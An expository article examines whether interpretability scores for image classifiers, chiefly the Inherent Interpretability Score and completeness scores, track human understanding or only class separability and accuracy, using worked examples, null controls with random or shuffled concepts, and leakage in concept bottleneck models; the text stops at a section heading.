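# When interpretability scores measure class separability or accuracy instead of human understanding

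## What interpretability scores claim to measure, and how accuracy can enter them

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained neural network has learned and why it gives particular outputs. They often need to compare how easy two networks are to understand, or check whether a new training method helped. Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often compute a number instead. An *interpretability score* is a number that needs no human participants and that its inventors offer as a measure of how well people can understand a model. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tabulates dozens for image recognition alone. In the survey's own comparison, a heat map counts as more understandable when it highlights fewer pixels, which is plausible but can be computed without anyone looking at the heat map.

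Some of these scores go up whenever the network gets more accurate. This could mean that more accurate networks are easier to understand, or that the scores are indirectly measuring accuracy. Telling which is true requires a little background on how a classifier works internally.

### Representations and separability

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called the picture's *representation* at that layer. Each position in the list is a unit, and a typical list has hundreds or thousands of units. The last step is usually a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies each number in the list by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It picks the class with the highest total. If $h$ is the representation, the totals are $Wh + b$, where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants.

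Researchers can also attach a separate linear classifier to any layer, as Alain and Bengio (2016) did in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, without altering the network. The *classifiability* of a representation is the accuracy that a simple classifier like this reaches on it. *Performance* is how well the model does its own task, usually measured by its accuracy on examples held back from training. Classifiability and performance are nearly the same at the last layer, because the model's own output comes from a linear classifier on that layer.

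Classifiability depends on *class separability*: how far apart the representations of different classes lie, relative to the spread within each class. For two classes and a single unit, the standard measure is Fisher's ratio, which Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, uses as one gauge of how hard a classification problem is:

$$F = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

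Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the unit's average values on the two classes, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are its variances within them.

Suppose a unit averages 2 on pictures of cats and 5 on pictures of dogs, with a variance of 4 in each class. Then $F = 9/8 = 1.125$. If the values in each class are normally distributed and the classes are equally common, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 3.5, and it sorts about 77% of the pictures correctly. If further training shrinks both variances to 1 without changing the averages, the ratio rises to $9/2 = 4.5$, and the same cut-off sorts about 93% correctly. In this simple setting the accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{F/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Fisher's ratio and accuracy determine each other.

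That calculation doesn't depend on what the unit responds to. A unit with the same averages and variances would score 4.5 whether it tracked pointed ears, which anyone could spot after a dozen pictures, or a weighted sum of 400 faint texture cues that nobody could name.

Separability can also come from a combination of units. Suppose two units like the one at the start of the example, each with a ratio of 1.125, have values that vary independently within each class. The class averages of their sum differ by 6, and its variance in each class is 8, so its ratio is $36/16 = 2.25$, which gives about 86% accuracy. A linear classifier combines units this way automatically, using thousands if needed, but a person who inspects the network one unit at a time sees only the weak separation in each.

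(Fisher's ratio has blind spots. Ho's example is two classes that form concentric rings. They never overlap, but their averages coincide, so the ratio is zero. No straight cut separates them either, though a curved one would.)

Alain and Bengio illustrate their probes with a picture of a lion next to a hex dump, which is the raw file printed as code. The hex dump contains more information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the danger in time to run away. They are right that a representation has to put information into a usable form. But the picture is usable by a person, while a probe measures whether information is usable by a linear classifier. Training for accuracy directly pushes the last layer towards a form that a linear classifier can use, and it is easy to mistake this for a form that a person can use.

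### What people can do with a model

*Legibility* is how well people can understand a model or its parts, as shown by what they can then predict, locate or describe. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present things in a form a human can understand, and complain that most evaluation until then had relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". Because this definition refers to a human, a test of interpretability should involve one. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define interpretability only relative to a particular user, who has a vocabulary and a limited capacity for computation, so a well-formed rule with a thousand conditions may still be of no use to anybody.

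Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses, and checks whether the explanation helps them do it better.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can stand in for experts.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation drops the people and uses a formal proxy, such as how few terms a model contains.

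Every interpretability score belongs to the functionally-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim say a proxy at this level is most appropriate once someone has validated it, for instance in experiments with people, but later work often skips this condition. They also list better prediction performance as an acceptable result at this level, but only for a type of model that earlier human experiments have shown to be interpretable. Accuracy is then a benefit in addition to legibility, so it can't also serve as the evidence for legibility.

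At the human-grounded level, they want an evaluation to depend only on the quality of the explanation, "regardless of the correctness of the associated prediction". One test they propose, forward simulation, has become standard. A participant sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their counterfactual version, the participant says what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reverses this task. The participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output after a change to the input.

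*Simulatability* is how accurately someone can predict a model's output, either on a new input (forward) or after a stated change to an input (counterfactual). The predictor no longer has to be a person, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human participants and language models. A participant can score well without understanding the model, because simply giving the right answer will match an accurate model's output most of the time.

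The word "simulatability" also has an older, stricter meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reserves it for models whose every calculation a person could work through by hand in reasonable time. Lipton estimates that most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would claim to hold a thousand in mind. Prediction tests are much less demanding, because someone might predict a huge network's behaviour quite well from a good rule of thumb without knowing how the network computes it.

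That ambiguity is typical, and it is Lipton's main complaint. Researchers want interpretability for several reasons: to trust a model, to get hypotheses about causes, to judge whether it will hold up in new conditions, or just to extract useful information from it. A model can serve one of these aims and fail another, so any claim about interpretability must first define the term. Lipton argues that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

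Interpretability matters when accuracy misses something. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if the model had been used to decide who needs treatment, asthma patients would have lost that aggressive care. The model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal this problem, but a person who can see how the model uses asthma might catch it. An interpretability score that mostly tracks accuracy would be least informative in cases like this.

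### The two objects researchers most often score

Much of the argument about interpretability scores concerns systems designed to be readable from the start and systems attached to a finished network.

A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier that first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applies the design to knee x-rays. One part of the network, $g$, maps the image $x$ to scores for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a second part, $f$, maps those scores to a grade of arthritis, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that concept and see the effect on the grade. Koh and colleagues distinguish *task accuracy* (whether the grade is right) from *concept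 accuracy* (whether the ten concepts are right), and they treat concept accuracy as the sign that such corrections will work.

The separation is less clean than it looks. One of their training methods minimises the two errors together,

$$L_Y + \lambda L_C,$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on the final answer, $L_C$ the error on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With a small $\lambda$ the network can bend its concept scores towards whatever improves the final answer. Those scores are continuous numbers, so there is room for it: a bone-spur score of 0.71 instead of 0.74 may carry a hint about the grade that has nothing to do with bone spurs. This is *leakage*, information about the answer that reaches the prediction through a concept score without being part of the concept's stated meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the harm plainly: the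 second stage comes to rely on the leaked information, and then neither the concepts nor the corrections mean what they seem to.

Accuracy can also enter through the concept labels. In their second task, Koh and colleagues identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, and they cleaned up noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it makes the attributes a function of the species. A network that recognises a crow by any means could then predict all 112 attributes without using the wings, so high concept accuracy on these labels partly measures species accuracy.

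A *sparse autoencoder* works on a network that already exists. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a representation as a few active items from a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the usual recipe. An encoder turns the representation $h$ into a longer list $z$, a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$, and training minimises

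$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes activity in $z$, so most entries end up at zero. A representation of 768 numbers might become a list of 6,144 entries, called *latents*, with a few dozen active for any given input. Single units in the original network often respond to several unrelated things at once, and researchers hope that each latent will respond to one thing a person can name.

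The training objective doesn't guarantee this, because its two terms reward faithful copying and sparsity, and neither involves a person. One routine check on a finished autoencoder replaces $h$ in the original network with the reconstruction and measures how much of the network's behaviour survives. This is a sensible check on the copying, but it measures performance rather than human understanding.

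### Why a score and accuracy might rise together

Suppose someone computes an interpretability score for twenty networks and finds that networks with higher scores tend to be more accurate. At least three different things could produce this correlation.

The formula for an interpretability score may include accuracy explicitly. *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), for example, builds its Inherent Interpretability Score from a ratio of two accuracies. Accuracy can also enter indirectly, through a term that behaves like Fisher's ratio or through labels that depend on the class.

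Alternatively, a common cause may raise both accuracy and interpretability. A larger and more varied set of training pictures could make a network more accurate and, separately, give it units that respond to recognisable things. People would understand such a network better, but a developer who raised accuracy in some other way would not make the network easier to understand by doing so.

Another possibility is that better models are easier to understand. Before testing this idea, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that richer representations, organised more by meaning, might both help a model with its tasks and help people understand it. For example, a network that tells wolves from huskies by the animal instead of by the snow in the background will do better on new pictures, and its units will probably be easier to name. But it is equally plausible that the last few points of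 accuracy come from faint texture cues that people can't see, which would make the more accurate model harder to understand.

Nobody can settle that from an armchair.

More plots of the same kind won't show which of the three explanations is right either, since all three predict the same rising line. Researchers can instead break the link between accuracy and meaning with a *null control*, a version of the system stripped of meaningful content. A valid interpretability score should fall on this version. If accuracy stays roughly the same and the score barely changes, then the score was not measuring legibility, however well people might have understood the original network.

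The reverse manipulation keeps accuracy fixed and changes the units. *Network Dissection* (2017) does this by multiplying every representation $h$ by a rotation matrix $Q$, which makes each new unit a mixture of the old ones. A linear classifier can be just as accurate after the rotation, because the weights $WQ^\top$ applied to $Qh$ give the same outputs as $W$ applied to $h$. So if a score changes under rotation, it depends on something besides classifiability, which may or may not matter to people.

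Separating a common cause from a real effect of accuracy is harder. It requires models that differ in accuracy but share the suspected cause, such as the training data or the architecture. It also requires human participants, because a score can't be used to validate itself. If people's understanding still rises with accuracy, that supports the idea that better models are easier to understand. If the relation disappears, a common cause is more likely. In practice it is very hard to change a network's accuracy and nothing else (stopping its training early, for example, changes every unit in it), so a single pair of models will rarely settle the question. The participants also need a task on which knowing the right answer doesn't help, or they could do better with more accurate models without understanding them better.

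## A score built from accuracy: the Inherent Interpretability Score

Many researchers expect a more interpretable network to be less accurate. To test whether this holds for networks trained purely for accuracy, Shen and colleagues proposed the Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS), a number meant to measure how interpretable a representation is. They computed it for a range of well-known image classifiers and found that the more accurate networks mostly scored higher. They concluded that interpretability and classifiability promote each other.

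Shen and colleagues treat an explanation as a translation of a representation into familiar concepts. Some of the information can't be translated, so a classifier that uses only the translation is less accurate. They take a small drop in accuracy as a sign that most of the representation was interpretable, but it only shows that the translation kept enough information to tell the classes apart.

### How the score works

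The computation starts with a library of concepts. For one kind of library, Shen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 to list the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They dropped long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to the class name, which left 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their other three libraries each contain 200 unnamed concepts made from pieces of images. A concept is a single patch in the Prototype library and a group of similar patches in the Cluster library. In the End2End library, an optimiser groups the patches to make the final classification as accurate as possible.

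Each concept then gets a vector as long as the representation. For a group of patches, this is the average of the representations that the network computes for them. For a phrase, Shen and colleagues use CLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase fits a picture, and look for the vector whose product with each picture's representation comes closest to CLIP's rating. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $C$, and $x$ now stands for the representation instead of the picture, the concept scores are

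$$x^C = C^\top x.$$

Nobody can read 4,751 scores at once, so the next step sets a fraction $s$ of them to zero, starting with the smallest in size. A new linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the scores that remain. Its accuracy, divided by the accuracy of a linear classifier on the full representation, is the *accuracy retention rate*:

$$\mathrm{ARR}(s) = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts at sparsity } s}{\text{accuracy from the representation}}$$

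The best number of concepts depends on the task and the reader, so Shen and colleagues do not choose one. They define the IIS as the area under the whole curve, $\int_0^1 \mathrm{ARR}(s)\,ds$, and estimate it from six to eight values of $s$.

This gives most of the weight to explanations that nobody could read. With 4,751 concepts, a sparsity of 0.9 still leaves about 475 of them active for each picture, so nine-tenths of the area comes from explanations at least that long. Explanations of ten concepts or fewer begin at a sparsity of about 0.998. They can contribute roughly 0.002 to a score whose usual maximum is 1. (The 200-concept libraries do better here, since ten concepts or fewer cover the last 5% of the range.)

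The retention rate itself is simple to work out. ViT-B and ViT-L are two sizes of the vision transformer, a common type of image network. On ImageNet, ViT-B reaches 80.58% from its representation and 78.50% from concepts, and ViT-L reaches 87.99% and 86.85%:

$$\frac{78.50}{80.58} = 0.974, \qquad \frac{86.85}{87.99} = 0.987.$$

ViT-L loses 1.14 percentage points of accuracy in the translation, and ViT-B loses 2.08. The rate equals one minus the points lost divided by the original accuracy, so the same loss lowers the rate less for a more accurate network. If ViT-L had also lost 2.08 points, its rate would have been 0.976, slightly above ViT-B's. ViT-L's higher original accuracy therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gap between their rates, and its smaller loss accounts for the rest.

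The cause of the smaller loss is unclear. ViT-L was the only image network in the main comparison pre-trained with a different method, and its input images were 512 by 512 pixels, while ViT-B's were 224 by 224. Either difference could affect both its accuracy and its retention rate.

### Why the concept names drop out

Suppose a library has at least as many concepts as the representation has dimensions, and $C$ has full rank, meaning that the concept vectors together span every direction. Suppose also that all the scores are kept, and kept unchanged. Take any linear classifier on the representation, with class totals $V^\top x + b$. A linear classifier on the concept scores has totals $W^\top C^\top x + b$. The two agree on every possible picture if $CW = V$, and full rank guarantees a solution:

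$$W = C^\top (CC^\top)^{-1} V.$$

The best linear classifier on the concepts is therefore exactly as good as the best one on the representation, so the retention rate is 1, apart from the effects of imperfect training. The only property of the concepts that the proof uses is the rank of $C$.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network's total for "dog" is $2x_1 - x_2$. The two supplied concepts are "beak", with the score $x_1 + x_2$, and "wheel", with the score $x_1 - x_2$. Half the beak score plus one and a half times the wheel score equals $2x_1 - x_2$. The concept classifier therefore recognises dogs exactly as well as the original did, but its explanation for each dog is a mixture of beak and wheel.

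In the real procedure, the concept names affect the IIS only when CLIP uses them to rate the pictures. Once the vectors are fixed, shuffling the 4,751 names would leave the score exactly the same at every level of sparsity. The full-rank result also shows that with enough concepts and no sparsity, even the vectors hardly affect the score.

That result is exact for a hard mask, which leaves the surviving scores alone. The default in the paper is a softer threshold. It replaces each score $x_i^C$ with

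$$x_i^C \max(|x_i^C| - t,\ 0),$$

where $t$ is the size of the largest score removed. When $t$ is zero, this squares each score and keeps its sign, so a beak score of 4 becomes 16 and a wheel score of 2 becomes 4. A linear classifier generally can't undo the squaring, so it may not match the original accuracy even when every concept is available.

Squaring with the sign kept is reversible, though, so the information is still there. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a result that covers this case. If a representation is sent through random concept vectors and then through any reversible function, a classifier that first undoes the function can reproduce the original network's predictions exactly. Shen and colleagues allow only a linear classifier by default, which can't undo the squaring. This is a real restriction,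 but it is unrelated to whether the concepts mean anything.

It's less clear how often the full-rank condition holds in practice. In the example code that Shen and colleagues published, there are 4,751 text concepts, more than the 2,048 dimensions of the representation from ResNet-50, a widely used image network. But all the text vectors come from a single CLIP model's ratings, and if those ratings vary in only a few hundred independent ways, the vectors may too. However, Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that representations often occupy a much smaller space than their number of dimensions suggests. If they lie in a linear subspace of $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are enough.

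### Fewer concepts, or sparser ones

The patch libraries have only 200 concepts, too few to span ResNet-50's representation. Some directions are lost, so the remaining accuracy depends on which directions the concepts cover.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, give a bound for this case. They fill the concept vectors with random numbers and ask how well a linear function of the concept scores can imitate a linear function $w^\top x + b$ of the representation. With $k$ concepts and $d$ dimensions, the expected squared error is at most

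$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2$$

when $k$ is smaller than $d$, and zero otherwise. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the representations along the direction in which they vary most. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) has a related result for class separability, which random concepts preserve with high probability once their number is on the order of $d$. For 200 concepts and 2,048 dimensions, the factor $1 - k/d$ is 0.90, so the bound is only about 10% lower than it would be with no concepts at all. The real error may be much smaller, since this is an upper limit, but the theorem gives little reason to expect 200 random vectors to do well.

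So with small libraries the choice of vectors matters, and a high retention rate means that they cover the directions that separate the classes. Averages of real image patches could easily do this better than random vectors, because even an average over a wing, a tyre and some gravel would point in a direction along which pictures differ.

Sparsity also restricts the classifier, but less than it may seem. Shen and colleagues zero out scores separately for each picture, so different pictures keep different concepts. At a sparsity of 0.999, about five of the 4,751 text concepts survive. There are some 20 quadrillion ways to choose five, so which concepts survive can carry a lot of information about the picture, in addition to their exact scores. A linear classifier can't use all of this information, but five active concepts are still a much looser limit than five yes-or-no answers.

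Only experiments can show how much accuracy meaningless concepts keep under these limits. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found that shuffling the concepts barely reduced accuracy in label-free concept models, whose method the text library follows. Shen and colleagues did not compute the IIS for random concept vectors or shuffled names. Their Prototype patches are chosen at random but come from real training pictures, so they don't serve as a null control. The study also had no human participants.

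### Why the ratio can rise with separability

Even when the concepts are meaningful, the retention rate can go up for a reason unrelated to them. Suppose there are two classes, like the cats and dogs in the earlier example, and the concepts always capture exactly half of the representation's Fisher's ratio $F$. The accuracy from the concepts is then $\Phi(\sqrt{F/4})$ instead of $\Phi(\sqrt{F/2})$.

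| Fisher's ratio of the representation | Accuracy from the representation | Accuracy from the concepts | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54.0% | 52.8% | 0.978 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 0.904 |
| 4.5 | 93.3% | 85.6% | 0.917 |
| 18 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.984 |

The concepts capture the same share of the representation in every row, but the retention rate varies from 0.904 to 0.984, and from the second row down it rises with accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so when two classes are very far apart, they can lose half their separability before many pictures end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. The calculation shows that the retention rate can rise even when the share that concepts capture stays the same. It can't show that the published correlation arose this way, because real networks distinguish a thousand classes and the share surely varies.

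The first row resembles a network that has just started training. Shen and colleagues followed ResNet-50 and ViT-B through training and found high scores in the initial phase, which they attribute to accuracy being similarly low with and without the concepts. Later in training, the score rose gradually along with accuracy. They say the early scores don't affect the use of IIS on finished networks, which is reasonable, since a barely trained network is easy to tell from a finished one. Still, a network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes gets a perfect score, because its accuracy is about 0.1% both with and without the concepts.

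### Variations that keep the correlation

Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis with several changes, partly to show that their result didn't depend on the details of the procedure. Some of the changes should have made the explanations much worse for a human reader.

In one version, Shen and colleagues reversed the order of removal, so that the concepts most similar to a picture went first and the least similar ones stayed. They tested this on five ResNets of different depths, using CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The scores fell sharply, from 0.780 to 0.354 for ResNet-152, the deepest, and from 0.695 to 0.284 for ResNet-18, the shallowest. A valid score should fall when the explanations get this bad. But the order of the five networks stayed the same, and it matched the order of their accuracies exactly. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the correlation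 between IIS and accuracy is an inherent property of the representations. The same result would also be expected if the correlation had little to do with the quality of the explanations, since readers could not use an explanation built from the concepts that fit a picture least.

Comparing patches with segments suggests the same conclusion. Patches are arbitrary squares, while segments follow the outlines in the picture, so a person might find segments easier to recognise. Switching from patches to segments in the End2End library raised the scores of the five ResNets by between 0.002 and 0.016, whereas going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 raised scores by about 0.08. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody tested whether people do find the segments clearer.

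The End2End library is a problem for the argument. Its 200 groups come from about 20,000 patches, 20 from each ImageNet class, and the optimiser assigns patches to groups to maximise classification accuracy. The objective has no term for whether the patches in a group look alike, so the optimiser will mix snouts with car doors if that lowers the error. The retention rate then measures how much accuracy is left after the optimiser has chosen concepts to preserve it.

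When Shen and colleagues train the network further to try to raise the score, the concepts no longer have names at all. Recomputing the full IIS at every step would be slow, so they use a simplified version in which a learned matrix replaces $C$. They train the network to classify well both directly from its representation and through 200 learned directions, none of which stands for a word or a patch. Only a tenth of these directions are zeroed for any picture.

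Over 200 passes through the data, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.66% to 77.36%, its simplified score from 0.965 to 0.981, and its original IIS from 0.953 to 0.958. ViT-B and two other networks also gained accuracy, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that improving interpretability improves classifiability. But both terms of the training objective optimised accuracy, and the original IIS rose even though no human-understandable concept was involved.

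Sparsity may not explain much of the accuracy gain. In a shorter run, ResNet-50 reached 76.62% with no directions zeroed and 77.07% with a tenth of them zeroed, so more than two-thirds of the improvement over the original network came without sparsity. Zeroing nine-tenths, which would leave a person far less to read, gave 76.67%. The main comparison is between the retrained networks and the originals, so extra training may explain some of the difference.

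### The case for the score

The formula doesn't guarantee that the IIS rises with accuracy. The score divides by the network's own accuracy, so if a network learned faint texture cues outside the concept library, the denominator would increase without the numerator increasing as much, and the retention rate would drop. This mostly didn't happen with the 200-concept libraries.

The correlation holds for all four libraries on ImageNet, and for text concepts on the bird photographs and two sets of small everyday images. It also holds on a few other datasets, though barely on one of skin lesions, where the scores of three ResNets range only from 0.912 to 0.915. It persists with a different method of fitting the text vectors, and Shen and colleagues report the same pattern for networks that classify videos. The correlation is clearest among networks of the same design. It can fail between designs,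 which shows that the score doesn't merely copy accuracy. ViT-B is less accurate on ImageNet than Swin-T, another transformer, but retains more of its accuracy (97.4% against 96.6%).

Separability could also plausibly make explanations easier to read. If the classes lie far apart, a few concepts may be enough to distinguish them, and a reader can check five concepts much more easily than fifty. Shen and colleagues found that retention rises with accuracy at high sparsity as well as low. This would benefit short explanations, provided that the concepts' names are accurate.

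Some of their examples suggest that the names can be useful. In one, the concept classifier mistakes a washing machine for a dishwasher, and setting a few wrong concepts, such as an oven, to zero corrects the error. In another, it recognises a dowitcher, a wading bird, mainly by the concept "a sandpiper". That is sensible because dowitchers belong to the sandpiper family, but it mostly restates the answer as a broader category, which GPT-3 had been asked to provide. A reader learns little about what the network responded to in the picture.

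Neither chosen examples nor the correlation can show how often explanations like these help. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not investigated the mechanism behind the correlation. They report that a CLIP-trained ViT-B scores higher on birds than the standard version, in line with its higher accuracy. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found no significant link between ImageNet accuracy and human interpretability across six vision models.

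### Completeness scores

The idea of judging concepts by the accuracy they recover is older than the IIS. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call a set of concepts complete if its scores are enough to recover a network's predictions. Their completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

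where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy reachable from the concept scores. They don't train a new classifier to find it. A small network maps the concept scores back into the representation space, and the remaining layers of the original network make the prediction. Subtracting chance makes the score stricter than a plain ratio. On a two-class task, 75% from concepts and 90% from the network give a retention rate of 0.83 but a completeness of only 0.63, and concepts that do no better than guessing get zero.

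Completeness doesn't measure meaning either. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) calculates its main term for a single yes-or-no concept and a two-class model. Suppose half of all pictures have stripes, and a model answers "tiger" for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The term is 0.9, which is how often someone could correctly guess the model's answer just from whether a picture has stripes. Swapping the labels "stripes" and "no stripes" leaves the term at 0.9.

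Yeh and colleagues are more careful about what such a number means. They say that completeness may be very high even when the concepts make no cohesive sense to people, in which case the network may be relying on something hard to explain. They also show mathematically that, under strict assumptions, principal components (the directions along which representations vary most) maximise a score closely related to completeness. They describe these directions as lacking human interpretability.

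For that reason they added a separate term to their concept search that rewards concepts whose nearest image patches resemble one another and penalises concepts that overlap. They tested the results on 20 graduate students, using artificial pictures in which five known shapes determined the answer. The students looked at ten patches for each discovered concept and picked out the shape they had in common. The students found all five shapes with the full method and an average of 3.9 with principal components. This test measures legibility directly, though only for simple shapes. It doesn't show how much the completeness term contributed, because the students never saw concepts from the version trained without it.

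## Concept models that stay accurate when the concepts mean nothing

A concept bottleneck model should reach its answers through named concepts, so its accuracy should depend on what the concepts mean. Researchers can check this with a null control, in which they make the concepts meaningless, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. To remove the meaning, they can replace the concepts with random words or random vectors, or keep the concepts but shuffle their labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a frog gets the concept labels of a lorry.

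Two papers from 2026 report such tests, and in both of them a common kind of concept model kept nearly all of its accuracy.

### Random phrases in place of concepts

*Concept Flow Models* uses phrases of one to five words drawn at random from a list of about 500,000, such as "river bright stone". The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. CLIP turns each picture and each phrase into a list of 512 numbers, and the dot product of the two lists is the phrase's score for that picture. A linear classifier then learns to predict the picture's class from the scores alone.

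With eight random phrases, the classifier was right 63.5% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 89.8% with 64 phrases and 92.6% with 512. A linear classifier working directly on CLIP's embeddings gets 94.6%, so the accuracy retention rate for 64 random phrases would be 0.95.

The paper also compares random phrases with the same number of concepts that a language model had written for the classes:

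| Pictures | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Written concepts | Directly from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 everyday classes) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 (101 human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

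Relevant concepts raise accuracy over random phrases by 1 to 2.5 points for everyday objects and by 13 points for birds. The gain is larger for birds probably because CLIP's vectors for phrases about plumage and bills point along directions in which birds differ, while the vectors for random phrases mostly don't. The classifier uses those directions and not the words themselves, so the larger gain doesn't show that the concepts' meaning matters to it.

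(Random phrases aren't perfectly empty, either. CLIP learned from real captions, and "river bright stone" may well score higher on outdoor scenes, which would help a little in telling deer from cars.)

### Shuffled labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the other version of the control. On CIFAR-100 it uses 892 concepts, which a language model proposed and CLIP labelled. The shuffle moves each picture's whole set of concept labels to another picture. This preserves how often each concept occurs and which concepts occur together, but the labels no longer carry any information about the picture they are attached to. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance accuracy, which is 1% here.

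The label-free concept model, which needs no human labels, scored 64.8% with the true labels and 65.3% after the shuffle. A *hard* concept model, which gives the classifier only a yes or no for each concept, fell from 62.0% to 1.0%.

The paper attributes the difference to the label-free model's continuous scores. When the labels are shuffled, the best guess about "has fur" is how common fur is overall, which is the same for every picture. If that guess is reduced to yes or no, it doesn't help tell pictures apart. The label-free model keeps the continuous score and rescales it so that every concept has the same spread across pictures. This makes even tiny, arbitrary differences between pictures large enough for a linear classifier to use.

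In the label-free model's favour, its usual recipe includes a filter that discards poorly learned concepts. The filter had to be switched off for the experiment because it would have removed every shuffled concept. A developer who followed the recipe would therefore have noticed that something was wrong, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### How the answer gets through

Concept models can stay accurate with meaningless concepts partly because many weak scores add up. Suppose a concept score separates two classes with a Fisher's ratio of 0.1, which gives only 59% accuracy by itself. If 60 such scores vary independently within each class, their sum has a ratio of 6, which gives about 96%. Real scores are correlated, so each additional score helps less. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, going from 64 random phrases to 512 added less than three points. Enough scores together reconstruct the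 representation, as the full-rank result predicts.

Meaningless concepts make a model's explanations worse. In one example from *Concept Flow Models*, a model activated concepts including "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for a picture of a cat.

A single score can also leak. Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common birds, and one of its concepts is "black wings":

| Bird | Black wings? | Large? | Score for "black wings" |
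|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | no | 0.97 |
| Raven | yes | yes | 0.92 |
| Gull | no | no | 0.08 |
| Swan | no | yes | 0.03 |

The *mutual information* $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Naming one of four equally common birds takes two bits. The true answer about the wings halves the possibilities, so it supplies one bit, but the score identifies the bird completely and supplies two. This is *task leakage*. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the correct answer, task leakage means that

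$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

The score also reveals the bird's size. In the table, knowing whether the wings are black tells you nothing about size, but knowing the score settles it. This is *inter-concept leakage*, in which a score carries more information about another concept $C_j$ than the true value would:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

Every score in the table is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. A user who sees 0.92 will read it as slight doubt about the colour of the wings. If the user then sets the raven's score to 1, the true value, the classifier is likely to predict "crow".

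These definitions come from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which takes the distinction from earlier work. Researchers first described the problem in 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al.) examined which parts of an image affected each concept score and found that a score could be accurate without relying only on the concept's own features. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al.) showed that continuous scores let the classifier exploit information about the answer or about other concepts.

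### What the remedies control

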